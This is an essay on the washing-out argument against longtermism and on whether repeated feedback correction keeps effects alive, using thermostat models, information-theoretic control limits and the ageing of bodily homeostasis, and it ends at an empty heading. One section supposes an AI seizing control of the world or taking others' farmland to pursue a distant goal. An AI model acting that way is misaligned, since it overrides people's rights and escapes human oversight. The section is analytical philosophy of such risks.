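# One-time interventions, repeated correction and the washing out of long-run effects

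## The washing-out argument and the reply from repeated correction

According to the washing-out argument in moral philosophy, nearly every action makes a foreseeable difference only in the near future. Its effects either fade within years or decades, or become so hard to predict that possible far-off benefits and harms cancel out when the choice is made. Philosophers have developed the argument mainly as an objection to longtermism, the view that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. The argument also applies to artificial agents, because it limits how much of the world an agent with a distant goal would have reason to change now. One reply is that the argument describes a single intervention, whereas an agent with a goal monitors the result and intervenes again whenever things drift.

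The washing-out argument usually compares an action's effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which spread and flatten until nobody can find them. J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), used a similar idea to defend utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right action is the one with the best results for everyone's well-being. An old objection to the doctrine is that if every result counts, and results go on forever, nobody can work out what to do. Smart assumed that remote results "become negligible or such as to cancel one another out". This phrase combines two different claims, that remote effects fade and that they offset one another, and effects that offset one another may each still be large.

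The washing-out argument starts by granting longtermists that the future is very large. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) assume that humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. They still get 100 trillion expected future people. The total is large mainly because the future could be so long, which is also the first reason Tarsney gives in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* for thinking that the far future holds more potential value than the near future.

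So if an action's effects stayed the same size for ever, the far future would settle almost every choice. Greaves and MacAskill, in the 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, show how lopsided the sum is. Let ΔS be the average difference per year that choosing one action over another makes to expected value during the near future, which lasts t years, and let ΔL be the average difference per year from then until some end date T. The total difference is

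t · ΔS + (T − t) · ΔL

If the near future is 100 years and civilisation has a one-in-a-hundred chance of lasting a billion years, the expected far future is 100,000 times as long as the near one. ΔL can then be a hundred-thousandth of ΔS and still decide which action is better. The argument's remaining step is that ΔL shrinks as the years pass. If it shrinks fast enough, near-term effects dominate however long the future may be.

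The washing-out claim applies only to the effects someone could foresee when choosing. Greaves and MacAskill point out that it is false of actual effects. Whether and when you cross a road affects which people later come to exist, and over a long enough time even that trivial choice almost certainly has larger effects than the ones you noticed.

### Effects that fade and effects that nobody can foresee

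David Thorstad separates Smart's two ideas most clearly in *The scope of longtermism*, where he describes three obstacles to expecting much from long-term effects.

Thorstad uses "rapid diminution" to describe cases where the probability of a long-term effect falls faster than its size grows. Suppose the long-term effects of an action follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the value of saving ten lives. The chance of doing more good than saving fifty lives is then below one in a million, and astronomical effects are so improbable that they add next to nothing to the expected value. Thorstad thinks many actions look like this because the effects of past events have often decayed, meaning that the world went back to where it would have been. Fifty years after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, economists comparing the most and least damaged areas found no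 statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some studies do find lasting effects. The African slave trade seems to have lowered social trust in the regions it hit hardest, and the plough may have changed the division of labour between men and women. Thorstad notes that such exceptions are few, that other researchers dispute many of them, and that most also had enormous effects at the time.

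In other cases the effect persists and perhaps grows, but nobody can say whether it will be good or bad. Thorstad's example is a driver who might crash into the future founder of a world government, or just as easily into the founder's chief opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage shaped the modern world, but historians still can't say whether the world is better for it. When the good and bad possibilities are about equally likely and equally large, they cancel in expectation. Thorstad gives several reasons to think this is common. Forecasters have a mixed record at 20 to 30 years and almost no record at centuries, and many experts refuse to forecast that far. Value also depends on many things at once. It is fairly easy to predict how many malaria deaths a batch of bed nets will prevent, but much harder to predict the nets' combined effect on population, growth and public services.

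Thorstad uses "washing out" only for this cancellation. Greaves and MacAskill use it for any shrinking over time of the expected difference an action makes. The wider sense is more convenient here because it leaves "decay" and "loss of predictability" as names for the two ways the shrinking happens.

Decay and loss of predictability need different remedies. To counter decay, something has to hold the effect in place, and steady effort may be enough, even if nobody checks the results. Steady effort doesn't help with loss of predictability, because doing more of an action doesn't make the direction of its effect any clearer. The remedy for that problem has to include information that arrives later.

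Thorstad's remaining obstacle is "option unawareness". There may be seventeen particular children whose treatment against blindness on particular days would greatly improve the course of history. A donor with $5,000 cannot pick that option, because the donor is choosing among half a dozen well-known charities and has never heard of it. Option unawareness limits human planners more than it would limit an agent that could search far more possibilities, and an agent that returns to a problem many times has more chances to notice what it missed.

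### The answer from attractor states

Thorstad allows that the long-run effects of a few actions do not wash out. The best example is the Space Guard Survey, which cost about $70 million and mapped roughly 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Its effects can last because extinction is permanent and astronomers can predict orbits far ahead.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in the revised version of *The case for strong longtermism*, build their general answer on cases of this kind. The worry is that the expected differences between our options might decay so fast that near-term effects contribute most of the value. They accept that this happens for some decisions, but deny it for a society deciding how to spend its money, because the world can enter conditions that tend to last for an extremely long time. They first called these attractor states and later persistent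 states. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green, which rolls about on the turf but stays put once it drops into a hole. If the world may soon enter one of several persistent states, and somebody can now shift the odds between a good one and a bad one, the effect of doing so will not wash out. As the forum post *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* points out, this requires only a short forecast. You need to know what could soon push the world into one of these states, and the effect then lasts because the state does.

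One intervention is enough if it moves the world into a stable state, because the world then stays there without further effort. The reply from repeated correction applies to cases where there is no such state to reach.

### How noise shrinks a forecast

Loss of predictability has a simple mathematical form, which Thorstad takes from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Before looking at any evidence, assume that actions of a given kind do good or harm with equal likelihood, so that their true values spread around zero with variance σ²(value). Now someone produces a forecast s of how much good a particular action will do. The forecast equals the true value plus random error, and the error has variance σ²(noise). The best estimate is then D · s, where

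D = 1 / (1 + σ²(noise) / σ²(value))

When the forecast is perfect, D is 1 and you accept the forecast in full. As the noise grows, D falls towards zero and your estimate moves back towards what it would be without the forecast. The far future gets less weight in this model only because forecasts about it are worse, not because people who live later matter less.

This becomes a model of washing out if the noise grows with distance in time. Suppose its variance rises in proportion to time and equals σ²(value) for a forecast ten years ahead. D is then one half at ten years, one eleventh at a hundred years and about one hundredth at a thousand. Suppose also that one programme is forecast to produce 100 units of benefit a year for the next 50 years, and another 50 units a year from year 200 to year 1000. Before adjusting for noise, the totals are 5,000 and 40,000. After the adjustment they are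 about 1,790 and 785, so the nearer programme has the larger expected benefit.

The value of a lasting benefit depends on how fast the noise in forecasts grows. If the variance rises in proportion to time or more slowly, a predicted benefit that never ends still has infinite total value. If the variance rises faster, for example with the square of time, even an endless benefit has a finite value today, and a good enough short-term project can be worth more. Nobody can currently answer the empirical question of which case describes real forecasts over centuries. The model also fits attractor states badly, since a forecast that an extinct species will still be extinct is no less reliable for the distant future than for the near future.

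### Schwitzgebel's stronger version

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2025) gives three separate arguments that we have no good grounds for expecting anything we can do now to have a non-negligible benefit a billion or more years from now. According to the most abstract, if there is any chance that the universe goes on forever and that an action has infinitely many good and bad effects, then the action's expected value includes both plus infinity and minus infinity, and their sum is undefined.

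Longtermists tell a story in which preventing a catastrophe now leads to a better distant future. In the argument from cluelessness, Schwitzgebel shows how easily one can tell the opposite story. Suppose a nuclear war today had a 5% chance of ending humanity but frightened the survivors into caution, so that the risk of extinction fell from 2% a century to 1.9%. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel concludes that we have no good way to tell which story to believe, and I think most readers will take the point seriously even if they doubt the numbers.

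In the argument from negligibility, Schwitzgebel grants that the stories point the right way but questions how long the effect could last. For your action to matter in a billion years, every link in a long chain of events has to hold, and at each link something may counteract the action or make it redundant. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is below one in 10 to the power of a million. Even on Schwitzgebel's far more favorable assumption of a 1% chance of a break per million years, the chain has only a 0.004% chance of lasting that long. Schwitzgebel does allow that some present actions might keep a stable balance of good over bad for a thousand years.

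### What follows for an agent with a distant goal

As Greaves and MacAskill describe it, the standard fear about a superintelligent AI is that it would have a reason to take control of the world, because more resources and fewer threats to its survival would help it pursue its aims, whatever they were. Its goal would then have a large causal footprint, meaning that pursuing it would change much of the world for a long time.

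Washing out seems to shrink that footprint. Suppose an AI system's goal is to have as many trees as possible standing in the year 3000. Seizing farmland this year and planting trees on it would greatly increase the number of trees in 2040. But by 3000, people will have cleared and replanted the land many times, so the expected difference is close to zero. If seizing the land also has downsides or risks today, the system has little reason to do it.

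Washing out does not restrain an agent that cares only about the year 3000 unless the differences between its options cancel completely. Such an agent only compares its options, and dividing every difference by a thousand leaves their order unchanged. Washing out restrains other agents when something nearer weighs against the distant goal, such as a task due this week or a rule against taking other people's land.

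### The reply from repeated correction

The tree planter in that example plants once and leaves. A real agent with that goal would presumably stay, count the trees and replant.

Engineers have terms for this difference, which the putting green can illustrate. Suppose the green has a chalk mark instead of a hole, and someone wants the ball to stay on the mark. The mark is the set point, the condition to hold. Each gust of wind is a disturbance, an outside influence that moves the ball away from the mark. The person is the controller, the term for whatever observes and corrects, including a thermostat, an organ of the body or a health programme. Placing the ball and walking away is open-loop control, which means acting without using observations of the current state. Nudging the ball a foot to the left every minute without looking is also open-loop control, and it might work in a steady wind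 but will fail in a gusty one. Closed-loop control means looking at where the ball is and pushing it back by the distance that remains, so that each action depends on the current error.

With those words, the reply runs as follows.

1. The evidence for washing out comes from single acts and events, after which whoever caused them did nothing more to keep the effect going.
2. An agent with a lasting goal acts repeatedly, and observes before it acts.
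3. Each correction cancels the drift since the last one, so the effect does not fade and errors do not pile up.
4. The world therefore stays near the agent's set point for as long as the agent keeps working, and the large causal footprint comes back.

Premise 1 is mostly right about the examples. The bombing stopped, and then people rebuilt. The rebuilding looks like closed-loop control by residents and governments with a different set point, which would mean that repeated correction explains part of the decay. One of the disputed exceptions in Thorstad's survey also fits the reply. Some researchers credit the Catholic Church with lasting effects on the psychology of Western populations, and the Church continued to act for centuries. Because this finding is disputed, it supports the reply only weakly.

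Longtermists have themselves proposed something close to premise 2. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could set up a fund that holds its money and pays out whenever a good enough chance to help the far future appears. They add that a future government might misuse the money in any given year.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The noise model shows why this premise is appealing. An agent that looks again every ten years never has to act on a forecast more than ten years old, so D need never fall below one half. But the agent has to see the drift, have some means of reversing it, and act before the drift has gone too far. How well any controller can do this depends on how much information it receives, and the amount needed differs enormously between a heated room, a damaged file and a chaotic pendulum. Each correction also uses energy, money or attention, and the corrections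 have to continue indefinitely.

The conclusion needs further premises that the short version leaves out. One is that the controller stays in place. Thorstad recounts how effective altruists put at least $30 million and many hours of work into OpenAI, hoping to steer the industry towards safety, but lost their places on its board in late 2023 after they complained. They could then no longer make the corrections they had intended. Schwitzgebel's arithmetic also applies to controllers, since one with a 1% chance of failing per million years has the same 0.004% chance of lasting a billion. Ageing bodies and malaria programmes show how controllers fail and what happens afterwards to the quantity they controlled.

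Another premise is that the set point stays fixed. An agent whose goal drifts will keep correcting just as diligently towards a different goal, without benefiting the original one. Whether the goal will stay fixed is an open question for AI agents on long tasks, and for firms and institutions meant to outlast their founders.

Finally, the long-run effect has to depend on what the agent does. If somebody else would have put the ball back on the same mark anyway, the agent has made no difference to where it is, even if it stays there for a thousand years.

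## Heating a room with one push, a steady push or a thermostat

A heated room is a good first test of the reply, because one line of arithmetic describes it. Suppose that an unheated room would settle at the outdoor temperature, and call the number of degrees by which it is warmer the gap. From one step to the next, the gap changes like this:

next gap = a × present gap + heating + disturbance

A step could be ten minutes. The number a is the share of the gap that remains after one step with the heating off. The disturbance covers open doors, sunshine and visitors. It is random, doesn't depend on earlier disturbances, and has mean zero and variance 1, so it typically moves the temperature by about a degree. The set point is a gap of 10 degrees.

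In a leaky room where a is 0.9, a single burst of heat raises the gap to 10 degrees. The expected gap is 9 degrees one step later, 8.1 after two steps, and less than half its initial size after seven. After 50 steps it is 0.05 degrees.

Now suppose a heater adds 1 degree at every step and nobody reads a thermometer. The gap grows until it reaches 10 degrees, where the tenth that leaks away in each step equals the degree the heater adds. It then stays there on average for as long as the heater runs. So repeated action is enough to keep the effect from fading, even without observation.

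A heater with a fixed output can't adjust to unforeseen changes. If an open window makes the room lose an extra 0.5 degrees per step, the heater still adds 1, and the average gap falls from 10 to 5. A thermostat can correct this because it measures the gap. The simplest rule is to supply heat equal to 10 minus 0.9 times the present gap, which should bring the next gap to 10. With the window open, this rule brings the gap to only 9.5, because it doesn't account for the extra half degree lost at each step. Engineers fix this by having the controller add up its past errors and raise the heating until the shortfall disappears.

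Even with the window shut, the blind heater controls only the average temperature. Each disturbance fades by a tenth per step, but new ones arrive before the old ones have gone. The variance v settles where v = 0.81v + 1, which gives 5.3, so the room is typically about 2.3 degrees off. At every step, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer cancels what remains of earlier disturbances. That leaves only the newest one, so the variance is 1. No controller of this kind can do better, because the newest disturbance arrives after the reading.

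### Rooms that do not settle on their own

If the insulation is perfect, a is 1, and a single push of 10 degrees leaves the room 10 degrees warmer than it would have been, even a thousand steps later. But every disturbance also persists, so the variance of the temperature grows by 1 at each step. The temperature has typically drifted about 7 degrees after 50 steps and 100 degrees after 10,000.

Here the push washes out because its benefit becomes unpredictable. It still changes the temperature by the same amount, but whether that brings the room closer to the set point depends on how the disturbances have changed the temperature. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, the chance that the room is closer to the set point than it would have been without the push is 76% after 50 steps and 52% after 10,000. The steady push doesn't help either, because adding a degree per step, which was right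 for the leaky room, heats this one to 50 degrees above the outdoor temperature by step 50, and the gap keeps growing.

If a is 1.1, errors grow by themselves, as in a spreading fire, and an error of 1 degree becomes 117 degrees in 50 steps. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper that applies control theory to AI agents, notes that under open-loop control disturbances accumulate without bound unless the system is stable by itself.

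A perfect thermostat holds the variance at 1 in all three rooms, because it cancels the old error whether 90%, 100% or 110% of it remains. The value of observation therefore depends on the room. After 50 steps without observation, the variance is about 5 in the leaky room, 50 in the insulated one and 65,600 in the one where errors grow.

The reply from repeated correction is based on a comparison between a single blind push and a thermostat. Unlike the push, a thermostat keeps acting and also measures the room's temperature. The leaky room example shows the effect of each difference.

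| Strategy | Expected gap after 50 steps | The same with an unforeseen loss of 0.5 per step | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One push, no reading | 0.05 | −4.9 | 5.3 |
| One reading, then one push | 0.05 | −4.9 | 5.3 |
| A push of 1 every step, no readings | 10 | 5 | 5.3 |
| A reading and a push every step | 10 | 10 | about 1 |

Reading the temperature once achieves almost nothing, because it lets you choose exactly the right push, but only half a percent of that precision is left 50 steps later. Pushing steadily stops the effect from fading but leaves the errors as large as before. Premise 3 of the reply is that the effect will not fade and that errors will not pile up, and these two claims need different evidence. For example, a foundation that has paid the same grant every year for a century has shown that it can keep acting, but not that it would notice if the grants stopped working.

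### When the thermostat breaks

So far the thermostat has never failed. Suppose instead that it has a 1% chance of failing at each step and nobody repairs it. The chance that it is still working then halves every 69 steps. The warmth from a single push halves about every 7 steps, so the thermostat makes the effect's half-life roughly ten times as long. (Leftover warmth after a breakdown delays the first halving to about step 78, but each later one takes 69 steps.) By step 500 the expected gap has fallen to 0.07 degrees, so the effect has washed out.

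The half-life now depends much more on the controller's failure rate than on the room. Better insulation that raises a from 0.9 to 0.95 would double the half-life of a single push, but with the thermostat installed it only moves the first halving from step 78 to about step 90. Cutting the failure rate to 0.5% doubles the half-life to 138 steps.

Once the thermostat fails, the temperature again depends on the type of room, and the failure does the most damage where the thermostat was helping most. The leaky room cools to the outdoor temperature. The insulated room stays near its last temperature at first, then wanders. In the room where errors grow, any small error the thermostat left grows to 117 times its size in 50 steps.

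### How much a bit of information can achieve

Real thermometers are imperfect, which limits how much a thermostat can achieve. Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit of information a controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than open-loop control could.

The theorem uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain the state of something is. If X is the state and p(x) the probability of each possible value, the entropy is

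H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (Lozano-Durán and Arranz, 2022) gives the example of a fair coin toss, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss that always lands heads, which has none. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. For the state X and the controller's action C, it is I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C). A blind controller's actions don't depend on the state, so the mutual information is zero.

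Write X′ for the state after the controller has acted. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

where ΔH(open) is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove with the same set of actions, whatever the starting uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a proof that needs only four steps.

1. Pick one action c and consider only the occasions when the controller takes it. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller that always took c would do, but from a narrower range of starting states. It therefore removes at most ΔH(open), and H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH(open).
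2. This holds for every action, so it also holds on average: H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH(open).
3. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
4. Combine these and subtract both sides from H(X). The entropy removed is at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH(open), and H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

Their example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, equally likely at the start. The controller can leave the state alone or flip it. Flipping it without measuring it leaves both states equally likely, so ΔH(open) is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the state whenever it is 1, so the result is always 0 and the one bit of information gathered removes one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the final state is also wrong 10% of the time. Its entropy is then 0.47 bits, so the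 controller has removed 0.53 bits, exactly the amount of information the sensor provided.

The same reasoning applies to a noisy thermometer. Suppose the leaky room's temperature has drifted without control, so that its variance is 5.3, and the thermometer's error has variance 1. A controller that cancels the whole measured deviation replaces the room's error with the thermometer's, leaving a variance of 1 before the next disturbance. Touchette and Lloyd show that it does better to cancel only a fraction P / (P + N), where P is the variance of the room and N that of the thermometer. Here the fraction is 0.84, and the remaining variance is also 0.84. The fraction is the same as D, the weight on a noisy forecast in Gabaix and Laibson's model. A controller with poor instruments should discount its readings, as a forecaster should, but it gets a new reading at the next step.

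Some entropy reduction needs no information. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an online explanation of the theorem, compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. It counts the earplugs as blind because they muffle every sound the same way, while the headphones have to detect each incoming sound to produce its opposite.

One bit of observation can make more difference than "one bit for one bit" suggests, because the baseline is the best that a blind controller could do from any starting point, which may be far better than it could do from the actual one. For example, a lock might have two equally likely codes. The right code puts the system in one definite state, and the wrong one scatters it at random over 31 others. A controller that learns the code uses one bit and ends with no uncertainty. A blind controller starting from the same place guesses wrong half the time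 and ends with about 3.5 bits of uncertainty. The theorem still holds, because a blind controller could have avoided adding uncertainty if there had been only one possible code. One bit of observation has made a difference of about 3.5 bits here, and observation can matter this much wherever a wrong action does a lot of harm.

An outcome can also have low entropy without being a success. In the two-state example, a sensor that is always wrong still lets the controller remove the full bit of entropy, but the controller always leaves the state at 1 instead of 0. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* tries to address this by measuring how far the result is from a goal. In one of the post's examples, an agent has to go out suitably dressed when rain is as likely as not. An agent that stays at home every day always fails, and it needs no information about the weather to do so. Because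 that result is perfectly predictable, it raises the blind baseline so high that Touchette and Lloyd's bound implies nothing about an agent that dresses correctly 99% of the time. The post's newer bound implies that such an agent has information about the weather, though it includes a correction term that the original doesn't need.

The theorem's main limitation for repeated correction is that it covers only a single action. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, explain that when a controller acts many times, only information that its earlier actions did not already reflect reduces the entropy further. Reading the thermometer twice in the same second is hardly better than reading it once. Nor can a controller gather all the information in advance, because each new disturbance creates uncertainty that no earlier reading could have removed,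 so holding the spread down for a thousand years requires continued measurement throughout that time.

### Too few responses, too late or too weak

A controller can have good information and still fail. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) divides a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and describes how each can fail. For example, readings can lag, decisions can stall, and actions can come at the wrong time or with too little force.

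The oldest general result about such failures is the law of requisite variety, from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, who represents the disturbance, picks a row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose no column contains the same outcome twice. With nine rows and three columns, any one outcome can then appear at most three times, so nine disturbances must lead to at least three different outcomes, however well the regulator plays. Measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. To hold the outcome constant, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

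When a column contains repeats, the environment absorbs some of the variety, and the regulator needs fewer responses. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of blow equally negligible, with a fencer, who has to parry each thrust differently.

A regulator's responses have to match the disturbances, however many responses it has. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) restates the law of requisite variety in terms of entropy, and in this version the part of the regulator's variety that counts is the mutual information between response and disturbance. A heater with twenty settings has plenty of variety, but that variety doesn't help control the room's temperature if someone changes the settings at random.

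An ordinary heater has only two settings, on and off, yet it copes with thousands of kinds of weather. This is partly because people accept any temperature within a degree or so, and partly because ten steps of on or off give 1,024 possible sequences. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) also points out a weakness in Ashby's law, which treats every state as equally different from every other. A regulator with one large, crude response can offset a large disturbance using very little information about it.

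Ashby argued in his book that, by the law, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to only one man's power, though people say it was total. That may be right about the detail of what millions of people did each day. It seems much less convincing for an order to invade a country, which takes only a few words and moves an entire army.

Ashby's game also assumes that the regulator responds before the outcome is settled. If the thermostat in the leaky room applies its usual rule to a reading that is one step old, it corrects errors that have already changed, and the variance rises to 6.8, worse than the blind heater's 5.3. With a reading two steps old, the temperature swings grow by about 10% at each step, without limit, although the room would have settled if left alone.

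A better controller estimates the room's current temperature from the old reading and its own actions since then. This reduces the variance to 1.8 for a delay of one step. But no calculation can recover the disturbances since the reading. With a delay of ten steps, the best achievable variance is 4.7 in the leaky room, so observing barely helps, and 34 in the room where errors grow by a tenth per step.

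Finally, the controller may be too weak. The variance of 1 assumed a device that could supply any amount of heat and also cool the room. The thermostat's rule calls for cooling whenever the gap exceeds 11.1 degrees, which would happen on about 13% of steps, but a heater can't cool. And if the heater can add at most 1.2 degrees per step and the window is open, the gap can't average more than 7 degrees, however good the thermometer, because better readings can't add heat when the heater is already at full power.

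In a room where errors grow, a controller with limited power can't correct errors above a certain size on its own. If a is 1.1 and the controller can push by at most 1 degree per step, it can reverse an error of 9 degrees, which grows by only 0.9. An error of 11 degrees grows by 1.1, which is more than the controller can offset, so only a lucky disturbance would bring the room back. If disturbances follow a bell curve, a bad enough run of them will eventually push the error past the 10-degree limit and out of the controller's reach. The controller therefore has a failure rate even if none of its parts ever breaks, and the rate is higher if another controller with a different set point is pushing against it.

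## Why the body's self-regulation weakens with age

The living body is the usual example of correction overcoming decay. A living person stays near 37°C for eighty years in all kinds of weather, while a corpse cools to room temperature within a day or so. The physiologist Walter Cannon named this ability homeostasis in the 1920s. *Homeostasis at different backgrounds* gives his definition as the sum of the processes that keep a cell's or organism's steady states within narrow limits.

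### How the body corrects blood glucose

Karin, Swisa and colleagues (2016) report in *Dynamical compensation in physiological circuits* that healthy people's fasting blood glucose stays within about 10% of 5 millimoles per litre (mM). When glucose rises after a meal, beta cells in the pancreas sense the change and release more insulin, which makes other tissues take up more glucose and reduces the amount the body produces. As glucose falls, the beta cells release less insulin. *Islet β cell mass in diabetes* describes an experiment in which people with normal fasting glucose had a large spike of insulin within minutes of a rapid glucose infusion. The whole correction takes minutes to hours.

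Karin and colleagues describe the loop with three equations, building on a model that Topp and colleagues published in 2000. G is glucose, I is insulin and M is the working mass of beta cells.

change in G = supply − (C + S · I) · G

change in I = p · M · ρ(G) − γ · I

change in M = M · h(G)

Supply is the glucose from meals and from the body's own production. C is the rate at which tissues remove glucose without insulin, and S is insulin sensitivity, or how strongly insulin lowers glucose. Each unit of beta-cell mass releases insulin at rate p · ρ(G), which rises with glucose, and the body clears insulin at rate γ. The growth rate of the beta-cell mass is h(G), which is positive when glucose is above the set point, zero at the set point, and negative below it.

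The first two equations work like the simple thermostat that left the heated room half a degree too cool when the window was open. With the model's parameters, if weight gain halved a person's insulin sensitivity, these two equations alone would leave fasting glucose about a third too high, because the beta cells release extra insulin only while glucose stays high.

The third equation removes this lasting error. While glucose is too high, the beta-cell mass keeps growing, and its logarithm is a running total of past errors. Growth stops only when glucose is back at the set point. By then the mass and the insulin have both doubled, which exactly offsets the halved sensitivity. Engineers call this integral control. In the model, less than 1% of the beta-cell mass turns over each day, so doubling takes months.

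Measurements in people fit this account. Over a day of meals, insulin levels in people with low insulin sensitivity follow much the same pattern as in other people but are higher. These are group averages, though, and could hide individuals whose bodies compensate badly.

The body may regulate blood calcium in a similar way. *Calcium/Phosphate Regulation* (2014) puts its normal range at 2.2 to 2.4 mM. When calcium is low, the parathyroid glands in the neck release a hormone that frees calcium from bone, makes the kidneys retain more and increases absorption from the gut. Low calcium also lets the glands grow. In chronic kidney failure, which makes the hormone less effective, the glands enlarge and release more of it.

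### When correction holds the wrong level or reverses

The glucose loop can fail in several ways. If the rates at which beta cells die or multiply change, the glucose level at which the two rates balance may rise. The loop then holds glucose steady at an unhealthy level, which is a case of goal drift. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the beta cells, so the loop loses its controller.

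The loop can also reverse. Very high glucose is toxic to beta cells, so above some threshold more glucose means fewer beta cells, less insulin and still more glucose. Glucose may cross that threshold if insulin sensitivity falls faster than the beta-cell mass can grow. *Evaluating the role of alpha cell dysregulation* objects that in Topp's model the beta cells disappear implausibly fast once glucose crosses the threshold, so the model is a better guide to why the loop reverses than to how quickly.

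Ageing alone need not disrupt the body's control of glucose. Karin and colleagues suggest that the glucose set point barely moves in old age, even though beta cells multiply much more slowly, because the death rate of beta cells drops steeply as glucose rises past 5 mM. In their model, a 50% change in the rate at which the body makes new beta cells shifts the set point by less than 10%.

### How recovery slows

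Even if single feedback loops tolerate some wear, the body as a whole may correct itself less well with age. Pyrkov, Avchaciov and colleagues (2021) tested this with ordinary blood counts in *Longitudinal analysis of blood markers reveals progressive loss of resilience*. They used data from a US health survey to build a formula that predicts a person's risk of death, with blood-cell counts and sex, but not age, as inputs. The logarithm of the predicted risk served as a single measure of a person's state at each test.

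They then looked at 1,082 customers of a Russian diagnostics company, aged 30 to 90, who had each had 10 to 20 tests over about three years. They excluded people whose scores resembled those of very frail patients, which left 407 people aged 40 to 90.

They estimated recovery time from how long a person's score stays above or below that person's own average. The correlation between one deviation and a later one fell roughly as exp(−εt), where t is the time between tests and ε is the recovery rate. The recovery time, 1/ε, is how long a deviation takes to shrink to 37% of its size. It rose from about two weeks at age 40 to more than eight weeks at 90. In terms of the heated room, the share of a deviation left after a week rises from about 0.61 to 0.88. If disturbances stay equally strong, the variance of the score should roughly quadruple. The variance did grow with age in every data set they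 examined.

This method infers recovery from natural ups and downs. *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction* proposes testing recovery more directly by exposing people to a known stress, such as exercise, a vaccination or a glucose drink, and then measuring them repeatedly. Pyrkov and colleagues do cite studies of surgical patients in which older people took longer to recover.

The recovery rate fell with age in roughly a straight line, and when Pyrkov and colleagues extended the line, it reached zero between 120 and 150 years. A body at that age would be like the perfectly insulated room, in which every disturbance persists and the variance grows without limit. Step counts from more than 4,500 people with fitness trackers gave a similar age. Pyrkov and colleagues concluded that human lifespan has an absolute limit.

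Almost everyone dies long before reaching it. To explain why, the study compares a healthy state to a valley with a ridge beside it. Disturbances push the body around inside the valley, and a large enough one pushes it over the ridge into chronic disease. As the recovery rate falls, the ridge's height falls linearly, but the chance of crossing it rises exponentially. This would account for the Gompertz law, the finding that adults' risk of death doubles about every eight years.

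Unlike the broken thermostat's constant failure rate, a person's risk of dying rises with age. A 30-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying within a year. If that risk never changed, the person would have an even chance of living another 690 years. But the risk doubles every eight years, reaching about 18% a year by the age of 90.

### Whether the limit is real

The evidence that recovery slows with age is stronger than the evidence for a limit on lifespan. The blood tests stop at age 90, so the estimate of the limit extends the trend by another 30 to 60 years, and small changes in the trend line change the estimate a lot. If recovery takes two weeks at 40 and eight weeks at 90, a straight line through the recovery rates (one divided by the recovery time) reaches zero at about 107. Jeanne Calment, the longest-lived person on record, lived 15 years past that age. If recovery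 instead takes three weeks at 40 and six weeks at 90, the line reaches zero at 140.

Richard Faragher, who studies ageing at the University of Brighton, objects in Gavi's *Is 150 years really the limit of human lifespan?* (2021) that such estimates assume no new medical treatments, which makes them less reliable the younger a person is. Pyrkov and colleagues partly agree. They argue that curing particular diseases would not raise the limit much, but they know of no law of nature that prevents slowing the decline in the body's ability to recover. The "absolute" limit therefore applies only as long as nobody can treat ageing itself.

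Other researchers have found different turning points, or none. Pridham and Rutenberg (2024) studied 845 Swedish twins, measured about every three years, in *Dynamical Network Stability Analysis of Multiple Biological Ages*. As in four earlier data sets, they found no instability, although the slowest recoveries took as long as a human life. Their method can't detect changes that last only weeks. They still expect a late tipping point, but their data may be too sparse to show it.

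A tipping point did appear in later work, but decades earlier than 120. Pridham, Rockwood and Rutenberg (2024), in *Aging health dynamics cross a tipping point near age 75*, followed 47,592 people in the United States and England. They measured f, the share of a list of health problems that each person had, and modelled its change as

change in f = (1 − f) · D − f · R

where D is the rate at which people acquire new problems and R is the rate at which they recover from existing ones. With age, and with each added problem, D rises and R falls. Until the early seventies the two balance when people have about 5% of the listed problems. After about 75 they balance near 90%, though most people die before they get there. Someone healthy at 80 may stay well for years, but is now drifting towards illness instead of recovering from it.

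These results don't directly contradict the estimate of 120 to 150, because illnesses that people report every two years and weekly changes in blood counts are different things. They do suggest that damage can outpace repair long before the body's fast corrections stop. Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, distinguish an age at which the chance of survival is exactly zero from an "effective limit" at which it is tiny. They think the distinction hardly matters in practice, because lives much beyond 120 are so improbable.

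### Damage that slows its own repair

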